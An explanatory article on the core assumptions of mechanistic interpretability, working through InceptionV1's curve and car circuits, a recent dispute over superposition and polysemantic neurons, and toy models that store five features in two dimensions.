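# Core assumptions of mechanistic interpretability: why researchers expect neural networks to decompose into features and circuits

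## The premises and the terms they use

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its answers. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. People choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the algorithm that the finished network runs, so researchers can't look it up. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their task to that of a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

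A programmer can count on finding variables and functions in a program because another programmer put them there. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have no such guarantee about the parts of a trained network. They assume five things: that the network contains features, which are internal parts that each stand for one concept; that a feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers; that features combine into circuits; that separately trained networks end up with similar parts; and that a person can understand these features and circuits.

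### How a network computes

A network works in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a fixed list $b$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry:

$$a = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

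Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one unit on that input, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector, a point in activation space. A neuron is a unit with its own nonlinearity. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights act as a template, so the sum is larger when the input matches them better. In the convolutional layers of many image networks, the network applies the same small template across the whole image.

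Most language models are transformers, which have a different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each, the residual stream. Its layers read from this vector and add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

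$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention module consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$. A transformer's neurons are the entries of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$, the hidden units of the MLP.

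Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can therefore ask how much any single component contributed. Many neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer model contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

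### Where the neuron axes are special

A direction is a fixed vector $v$ in activation space. If $v$ has length one, projecting an activation vector $a$ onto it gives a single number, $v^\top a$, which measures how strongly that direction is present. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ points along one coordinate axis. Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture.

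An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU ties a layer's computation to one particular set of axes. Suppose a layer has two units and the sum $Wx + b$ is $(3, -1)$. ReLU turns this into $(3, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives about $(2.8, 1.4)$. ReLU leaves this unchanged because both entries are positive, so rotating it back gives $(3, -1)$ rather than $(3, 0)$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

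The residual stream has no such step. Every layer reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we apply any rotation $R$ to the token vectors, replace each writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$, and replace each reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}$, the whole stream rotates but every layer receives the same input as before, since $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}Rh = W_{\text{in}}h$. The architecture therefore does not favor the stream's 217th coordinate over any other direction, which is why Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes.

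This argument doesn't fully hold for real transformers, whose stream coordinates are somewhat special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, an algorithm that updates the weights during training and normalises each dimension separately. The paper rules out layer normalisation and rounding error as the cause.

### Reading activations and changing them

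A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. To study tense, for example, the researcher records a layer's activation vectors for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence as past or present tense, fits the classifier, and tests it on new sentences. If it predicts tense accurately, the layer contains information about tense. This conclusion may not hold if the probe is powerful. Bereska and Gavves (2024) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that such a probe's score can reflect what the probe has learned to compute rather than what the network represents. Even a very simple probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

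Researchers intervene on a network's internal activations to find out whether the network uses them. Ablation removes an activation, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the same part's activation on another input. If the output changes, the part mattered, at least for those inputs.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain what each kind of evidence can support, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows that this edit has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak. A good share of the disputes in this field come from the gap between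 showing an effect under tested conditions and establishing these broader claims.

### The claims of 2020 and the lists of 2026

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1, presents the assumption that networks decompose into features and circuits as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, called universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The first two claims also include the idea that people can rigorously study and understand features and circuits.

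"Zoom In" calls its claims "deliberately speculative" and models them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. According to the paper, research on circuits would continue with a narrower scope if the claim about universality turned out to be false, but it would not continue if the claim about features or the claim about circuits did.

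Six years later, different researchers list different assumptions. In a footnote to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give three working assumptions: networks encode the state of internal variables, or features, in their activations; successive layers transform and combine these features in circuits; and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can, to some degree, describe. The footnote mentions neither directions nor universality, but the main text includes linear representability among four assumptions that guide the research. The other three are locality (features and circuits sit in particular components), sparsity (each feature or circuit is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs) and compositionality (complex computations arise from simpler, modular ones). Simon and colleagues add that the field does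 not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and they list formally defining "feature" as an open problem.

Barez and colleagues formalise four hypotheses and regard none of them as rigorously proven. Three are close to the older claims:

- **Linear representation:** a direction in activation space can effectively represent a concept.
- **Superposition:** a model encodes more features than its activation space has dimensions, so that the feature directions cannot all be at right angles.
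- **Universality:** models that train independently on similar tasks tend to develop similar representations or algorithms.

The fourth premise, privileged access, holds that a language model can access facts about its own computation that an outside observer of its behaviour cannot reliably recover. It concerns whether models can explain themselves, not whether they have parts, and it is unrelated to the idea of a privileged basis.

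Barez and colleagues define features and circuits before listing these hypotheses, so the list omits the claim that features exist and starts with the form a feature takes. In 2020, the existence of features was itself a speculative claim.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for different objects, which makes these premises harder to pin down. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, but in practice they mean a direction in a layer, often a single neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary, and in work that uses one, the features are the dictionary entries. In a circuit diagram, a feature is a node, although Barez and colleagues also allow a node to be a whole attention module or MLP. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace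 of a representation and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

The entries a dictionary learns can differ from the model's features. In the essay *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith (2024), a sparse-autoencoder researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a model that stores coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. The model has six features, but a dictionary with spare capacity may learn nine entries, one for each combination, and every entry will look meaningful.

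Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature in 2022 and were not fully happy with any of them. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If a feature must be a property that humans understand, the definition excludes any chemical properties that a protein-folding network may represent but chemists have not yet discovered. They settled for now on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves prefer to require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, which would exclude the nine coloured shapes.

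The most useful definition for testing the premises, close to that of Barez and colleagues, is that a feature is a part of a network's internal representation that stands for one concept and affects what the network does. This definition doesn't specify the feature's shape or require that people have a word for the concept. Identifying a feature therefore requires an intervention, because a probe alone cannot show that the representation affects what the network does.

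### Five premises, weak and strong

Researchers already distinguish between weak and strong forms of two of the premises, directions and universality. The other three need the same distinction, because evidence for the weak form of a premise is often mistaken for evidence for the strong form.

| Premise | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Features exist | Some parts of the activations stand for one concept and affect the output | The whole representation breaks down into such parts |
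| Features are directions | Many concepts correspond to directions | All concepts do |
| Features combine in circuits | For some tasks, a small subgraph does the work | The whole computation breaks down into such subgraphs |
| Parts recur across models | Independently trained networks learn the same algorithms | They learn the same representations |
| Parts are legible | A person can describe some parts briefly and still predict what they do | A person can do this for every part, and for the algorithms they make up |

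**Features exist.** The main reason to expect features is that the same things, such as dogs and dates, recur in the world. A network that represents each of them once and reuses the result can work with a more compact description. The strong form of this premise, which Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, also requires that the meaning of one feature not depend on the values of the others. Otherwise, nobody could study the features one at a time.

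A network that handles a concept competently while no part of it stands for that concept would count against the strong form. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this tacit representation. For example, a chess program might follow the rule for how knights move by using many separate heuristics, with nothing inside it that represents the rule. Dennett argues that some representation must be tacit, because a system that always acted by consulting an explicit rule would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. The weak form is much harder to refute, because it would fail only if ablating and patching candidate features generally had no effect.

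**Features are directions.** On the strong form, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ its strength on input $x$. The strengths can be wildly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, is linear. Elhage and colleagues expect this format mainly because it is convenient for the next layer: a neuron there can pick out a feature with one weighted sum, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to unpack. They also argue that separate directions may help a network to generalise beyond the cases near its training examples.

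Finding a concept that the network demonstrably uses but no single direction captures would refute the strong form. However, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. Elhage and colleagues concede that one can redescribe even their nonlinear examples as linear ones with more exotic features, so a fair test requires researchers to specify the features beforehand.

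**Features combine in circuits.** A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, made of parts and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable task. In an ordinary layer, the connections are weights. If $u$ is a direction in one layer and $v$ a direction in the next, the weight between them is $v^\top W u$, where $W$ is the weight matrix connecting the layers. Olah and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands two connected features should be able to understand the weights between them, and that understanding enough circuits might eventually explain the whole model's behaviour.

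This premise is the easiest to test, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Researchers also examine faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation reproduces what the network computes. A circuit fails if ablating everything outside it destroys the behaviour, or if it works on the prompts used to find it but breaks on others. It fails in a subtler way if several different subgraphs do equally well, since there would then be no reason to call any one of them the mechanism. Behaviour that no small subgraph can account for would be a problem for the strong form of the premise.

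**Parts recur across models.** Networks that learn from similar data face the same problem, and Simon and colleagues liken the expected result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions. If two networks solve a task with the same algorithm but encode it differently, the strong form of this premise is false, but the weak form can still be true. If they use different algorithms, the weak form is in doubt too. Similarity is easy to overstate. Olah and colleagues note that a detector of fur texture in one network could correlate highly with a detector of dog bodies in another, although the two features differ in important ways. If the strong form is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. Otherwise, they may have to start again with each new model.

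**Parts are legible.** A part is legible if a person can describe it briefly and accurately enough to predict what it does. Researchers hope for legible parts partly because Elhage and colleagues found the features described so far "strikingly understandable", and partly because some concepts may be so useful that any learner will arrive at them. Neither reason covers everything a network might compute. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts passes through an internal loop. Such a variable would have a precise job but match nothing in the input or output, so a description based on the texts that activate it would fail. If such parts are common and matter to the output, they would count against the strong form. The weak form would fail if short descriptions generally could not predict what a part does on new inputs.

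The claims that features are legible and that they are directions are logically independent. A network could store everything along directions that no human can interpret, or store ordinary concepts in a format more complicated than a line. Smith calls the combination of the strong forms of both claims the "strong feature hypothesis". On this view, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith wrote in the essay's title that this view could be wrong, and in a later review of the essay that "is wrong" would have been better.

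One reader of the essay objected that current techniques cannot distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features are unintelligible. Smith replied that they can in principle, because finding a structure that clearly has a function in the algorithm but does not break down into independent directions would disprove the strong claim about directions, whether or not anyone can interpret the features.

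## An image classifier's curve detectors and its cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier that learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in which roughly a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog. It was trained only to guess a photograph's category, yet Olah and colleagues found neurons in it that respond to curves, wheels and dog heads. Most of their 2020 evidence for features and circuits comes from this one network. Many researchers at the time believed that image classifiers respond mostly to texture, or to patterns that people cannot see, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken.

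The relevant layers have names such as 3b and 4e, and 3b:379 means neuron 379 of layer 3b. These layers are convolutional, so a neuron has many activations for a single photograph, one for each position.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Layer 3b contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to understand them in a week, but the work reported in *Curve Detectors* (2020) took months. They chose curves as a middle case between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted were present in the first layers of such networks, and ear or face detectors, which many doubted existed in later layers. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled experiments possible.

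One line of evidence is feature visualisation, a method that repeatedly changes the pixels of an image to make a chosen neuron fire more. For these ten neurons the result is always a curve, even when the optimisation includes a term that favours variety among the images. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method shows what causes the neuron to fire, not just what correlates with its firing. But it shows only what excites the neuron most, so it could miss a second feature that the neuron responds to more weakly.

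The researchers tested neuron 3b:379 on ordinary photographs, where it fires in 11% of cases. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels matched the activations well where the neuron fired strongly, and the off-angle curves gave the most negative values before ReLU.

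The results were less clear for weak activations. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves seemed to fall where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation by its probability, which gives each kind of image's share of the neuron's average output. By the human labels, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of that output. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling mistakes. When they traced which inputs had driven the neuron on "unrelated" images, they often found faint curves that the labeller had missed. Their explanation is plausible, but the tracing uses the network's own weights to decide what counts as a curve.

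Simple computer-drawn curves gave cleaner results, pushing the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons tolerated a wide range of radii. They responded more strongly to a sharp angle as the researchers rounded it into an arc. The researchers also rotated photographs and plotted each neuron's response against the angle, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Each neuron's response forms a bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, the neuron tuned to the next orientation starts.

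The same drawings showed that the detectors are fragile, because barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could move an activation by several standard deviations. They also revealed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations that the ten neurons cover. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

The remaining evidence comes from the connections. Layer 3a, just before 3b, contains simpler curve detectors. Each of them connects to a neuron in 3b through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When a 3a detector and a 3b detector share an orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation, so the 3b detector responds when small pieces of curve line up into a longer one. The weights from 3a detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at the same positions. From one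 3b curve detector to the next, the pattern of weights rotates by the same angle as the curve. The neurons that take input from the curve detectors detect curved shapes themselves, such as circles and spirals.

Olah and colleagues then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and report that the result "significantly" mimics the original neurons. I think this is the best evidence for legibility in this case, because a description good enough to rebuild a part must capture most of what the part does. They concede that they can't explain many of the smaller weights and may have missed a rare second use of the neurons.

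A person might have guessed in advance that the network would detect curves, but the researchers did not expect its high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons confused them at first, but seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Their discovery suggests that the researchers' method can find features they were not already looking for.

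### A car detector made from windows, bodies and wheels

A curve is a simple shape, and a critic could grant curve detectors while doubting that anything similar happens with objects. The car detector in layer 4c is a better test of the claim that features combine in circuits. Its activation at one place in the image is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{c}\sum_{p} w_{c,p}\,x_{c,p}\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer, $p$ over the positions in a small window, $x_{c,p}$ is the activation of neuron $c$ at position $p$, and $w_{c,p}$ is the weight for that neuron at that position. Because each position has its own weight, the same wheel can count for the car detector in one place and against it in another.

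The car neuron's most important inputs are detectors for car windows, wheels and car bodies. The window detector excites the neuron from the upper part of the neuron's input area and inhibits it from the lower part. The wheel detector does the reverse, and the car-body detector excites the neuron mainly from the lower part. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a window counts $+1$ above and $-1$ below, a wheel counts $-1$ above and $+1$ below, and $b$ is zero. Windows over wheels give $1 + 1 = 2$. The same parts upside down give $-2$, which ReLU turns into zero. The neuron therefore responds to how the parts are arranged, which a texture detector would not do.

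Another circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons take input from both and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this solution, because a neuron that responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement would have been simpler. They recommend testing a circuit by editing its weights and predicting the result, but they left that test of this circuit to a later article.

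### Cats, cars and dogs on the same neurons

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether the three share some subtler property and decided that they do not. Their feature visualisations for the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

A neuron like this makes circuits much harder to read. In the car detector, each weight connects one feature to another, such as wheels to cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections, which researchers can't examine separately.

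The same problem appeared in the car circuit one layer further on. Layer 4c has a neuron that responds to cars and, as far as the researchers could tell, to nothing else. They expected another such neuron in the next layer, but the car neuron's strongest connections went to neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it was too odd to be an accident, because the network had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again.

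They suggested that this arrangement saves neurons. It depends on a later layer to work out whether a car or a dog is present, which the layer could do because the two seldom appear at the same place in a photograph. A later neuron with positive weights from all of these neurons and a high enough threshold would fire for a car, which excites all of them slightly, but not for a dog, which excites only one or two.

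The idea shaped the next several years of research. If networks routinely store features across shared neurons, the neuron is the wrong unit of study, and researchers need another way to find features.

### Curve detectors that no single neuron provides

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, using billions of activation vectors sampled from ImageNet photographs. Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a direction that can combine many neurons, so the method can find a curve detector that no single neuron represents.

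Using the drawn curves from 2020, Gorton showed that some dictionary features closely match the known curve neurons and that several others respond to orientations in the gaps between them. These additional detectors support the claim that features are directions, since examining neurons one by one would miss them. They also show that the network is more orderly than it had seemed. The gaps were odd because photographs contain curves at those orientations too.

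The autoencoder also split some neurons that had seemed to respond to a mix of things. The double-curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two curves and a remaining double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had produced this last feature in error, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many entries at once. Each time, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. Another neuron, which detected boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

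Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples, but doesn't count how many features are as clean as the ones shown. The tests also cover only what excites a feature, so the missing curve detectors remain candidates until an intervention shows that the network uses them. The results with drawn stimuli make them better candidates than most.

Each layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches that process patches of different sizes, and a single feature can be spread across more than one branch. Gorton at first wrongly expected each feature to stay within the branch that suited it, and so trained on one branch at a time as a shortcut. When Gorton later trained on all the branches of 3b together, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch, and many others were spread across branches.

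*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes two dictionary features in layer 4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, that both feed a feature for animal faces in layer 4c. This resembles the dog-head circuit from 2020, with learned directions in place of neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes

Nick Cammarata co-wrote both of the 2020 papers above and helped introduce superposition, but he now disputes the evidence for it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that researchers misread both standard examples, the cat-and-car neuron and the car hidden among dogs. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay "a working hypothesis".

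According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts both contain this shape. It also appears in fox faces, some rising flames and some jets of water, which excite the neuron too. Soft, rounded shapes suppress the neuron.

This contradicts what Olah and colleagues wrote about the same neuron, and the disagreement is mostly about feature visualisation. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) explains the new argument in *推翻一切！* (2026). ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, so feature visualisation that maximises a neuron's activation will add whiskers and fur to the image. In 2020 Olah and colleagues took these additions to be what the neuron represents. Cammarata constrained the procedure so that the image stays close to how real photographs activate the neuron,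 and he also studied what lowers the neuron's activation.

The new account is attractive because it makes testable predictions. Anyone can draw V shapes with no cat or car in them, vary the angle, and see whether the activation changes with it, as the researchers did for curves. But the account still has to explain the cat legs in the 2020 description. And if the old procedure added whiskers because they raised the activation, then whiskers do excite this neuron, at least in artificial images. The V shape may be the best short description of how the neuron responds to photographs and still be incomplete.

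So far, the evidence for this reading is Cammarata's inspection of images and connections. The evidence for the curve detectors also includes hand labels, tuning curves and a rebuilt circuit.

### Whether anything reads the hidden car

Cammarata interprets the car-and-dog circuit similarly. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera squarely and look the same on both sides, such as a dog looking into the lens or a car seen from the front. Feature visualisation had produced only dogs because the training set contains many more dogs than cars. On this account, the network groups dogs and cars by pose and passes this information to later neurons for both.

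This would explain why the car neuron connects to these neurons, but it would not by itself rule out superposition, because a set of pose neurons could still carry a hidden car signal for later layers to pick up. Cammarata's more important claim is that later layers don't pick it up: "But nothing reads that combination." He concludes that the network was generalising and combining features in the ordinary way.

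This claim has some experimental support, since AI agents helped him by tracing gradients through the circuit and ablating parts of it. But it is a claim that something does not exist, so its strength depends on how thorough the search was. A single later neuron that reads the whole combination would be easy to spot in the weights, but a car signal that many later neurons each pick up weakly would be harder to find.

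Cammarata also says that this circuit was the only one of its kind in the 2020 paper, that he never saw another, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second. Superposition, an idea that redirected much of the field, therefore got its first support in a real network from one example. That example is now much weaker evidence for superposition, though this does not refute the idea, which has had other evidence since.

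### Retrained networks and a squeezed layer

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a bigger problem than the two odd neurons, which could be exceptions. In 2020 the researchers could interpret almost none of that layer's neurons. Cammarata thinks design flaws in the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was.

To test this, Cammarata trained networks with newer designs. DeepTech identifies the main one as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, so each layer adds to a running sum as in a transformer. When the network has the same training data and about the same size, he finds 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and calls the network broadly legible at every size. Many kinds of car share one neuron in the small versions but are divided among different neurons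 in the large ones.

If this is right, the confusion in InceptionV1's late layers is weak evidence about neural networks in general. It would also mean that legibility depends on design choices engineers made for other reasons, and a future design could make networks less legible.

The percentages depend on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as "easily interpretable". He has put the network online, so others can look at the neurons and disagree. A published measurement suggests the opposite of what the percentages do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. Across nine models, neither larger networks nor larger datasets made the task easier, and none of the newer models beat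 GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1).

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cammarata finds little difference in legibility across the network sizes he studied, but he credits newer architectures with a large improvement, while Zimmermann and colleagues saw none. Their participants had only a handful of images to go on, whereas Cammarata had better visualisations, the connections between neurons, and years of practice. The neurons of newer networks may be understandable to an expert with good tools but no easier than before for someone looking at a few pictures. Until someone runs a test with right and wrong answers on the retrained networks, I would rely more on the published measurement for how easy neurons are to read at a glance, and treat the 99% as an expert's opinion about what those neurons turn out to mean.

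Cammarata's other experiment tests superposition directly. If networks represent unrelated features with the same neurons when they run out of neurons, removing neurons should make them do this. He cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Layer 3b has no residual connection around it, so everything the later layers receive has to pass through those ten neurons.

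According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were interpretable and had broader roles than before. One responds to curves and loops in general and replaces the separate detectors for each angle. Two respond to round shapes. Ten neurons are few enough to examine individually, so this result depends less on sampling than the percentages do.

It is a harder test for some versions of superposition than for others. The 2020 explanation was that cars and dogs can share neurons because they rarely occur together. Curves, edges and textures occur together all the time, so the original explanation also makes them poor candidates for sharing. Squeezing a late layer, where features include breeds of dog and makes of car, would be a stronger test of Cammarata's view.

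He also disputes what sparse autoencoders find. Leiphone reports that in his tests the dictionary features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. If that also holds in the early layers of InceptionV1, it is hard to reconcile with Gorton's examples, in which the dictionary features respond more narrowly than the neurons. The extra curve detectors are a problem for him either way. They respond to an ordinary feature, curves, at orientations for which InceptionV1 has no single neuron, so studying neurons one at a time would miss them.

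### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's explanation for neurons that respond to several things is what he calls "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts with one job and then takes on others. Each new job resembles the one it developed from but may have nothing obvious in common with the first.

In his example, a language model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic, but the middle step explains the connection. Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote, and says he can now watch neurons grow this way during training. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, its deep layers again came out messy. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them spreading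 to neighbouring features.

This claim is weaker than "one neuron, one concept". A good description of a neuron would have to include its main function, the functions that developed from it, and perhaps the order in which they appeared. The description could still be brief enough to be useful if these chains of functions are short.

A patient observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Leiphone gives an example that runs from yellow rapeseed flowers to dogs in a field of flowers and on to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but many other steps would have been too. The theory therefore needs evidence that an observer could not make up afterwards. Training records can provide some, because if the theory is right, the middle links should appear before the later ones. For example, a neuron that responded to "do it yourself" before "diy" would not fit the theory.

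Training the same network several times from different random starting points would provide more evidence. If networks put unrelated features in the same neuron merely because they do not interfere, many combinations are about equally good, so a neuron that responds to cats should also respond to cars in one run and to something quite different in the next. If a neuron instead starts by responding to one thing and comes to respond to a related thing as well, the combinations may change from run to run, but the things combined should be related every time.

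## A small network that stores five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features that InceptionV1 uses, so arguments about its cat-and-car neuron are hard to settle. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using toy models, networks so small that the researchers could choose the features themselves. They wanted to know whether and when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

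### Compressing a list and rebuilding it

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each of which counts as one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector $h$ with $m$ entries and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

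Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network projects $h$ onto $W_i$, adds the bias $b_i$ and applies ReLU. The projection also picks up every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $W_i$, and this unwanted contribution is the interference. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers set:

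$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, storing more than $m$ features never helps, so the network keeps the $m$ most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network again kept only the five most important. As they made the features sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones.

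### Why rare features can share a dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can use $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. In the second case, it reconstructs the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is active, both reconstructions are exact, because the input to ReLU for the absent feature is negative and the output is zero. If both are active at full strength, they cancel and the network loses both.

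Suppose the two features are equally important, each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, and the shared layout has no bias. Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, and its average loss is $p^2/3$. Dropping a feature gives an average loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, even if the network always guesses that feature's average value. At $p = 0.05$, the losses are about 0.0008 for sharing and 0.016 for dropping, a 19-fold difference. If both features are always active, the loss from dropping one is a quarter of the loss from sharing. The two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$.

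The best layout is the one with the lowest loss, so the solution should switch abruptly where the losses cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and looked for it in trained networks. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, varied how often the features were active, and trained ten networks at each setting. The networks switched sharply between dropping the second feature, having both features share the dimension, and giving the second feature the whole dimension, much as the calculated losses predict.

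The same reasoning applies to larger networks. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. On those inputs, ReLU removes all negative interference without adding error, and a small negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

### The pentagon

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best of the trained networks arranged the features as the corners of a regular pentagon. If each feature's vector has length one, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.309$, while vectors that are not neighbours overlap by $\cos 144° = -0.809$. Setting every bias to $-0.309$ exactly cancels the leakage from one neighbour at full strength.

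| Active at strength 1 | Projections onto directions 1 to 5 | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

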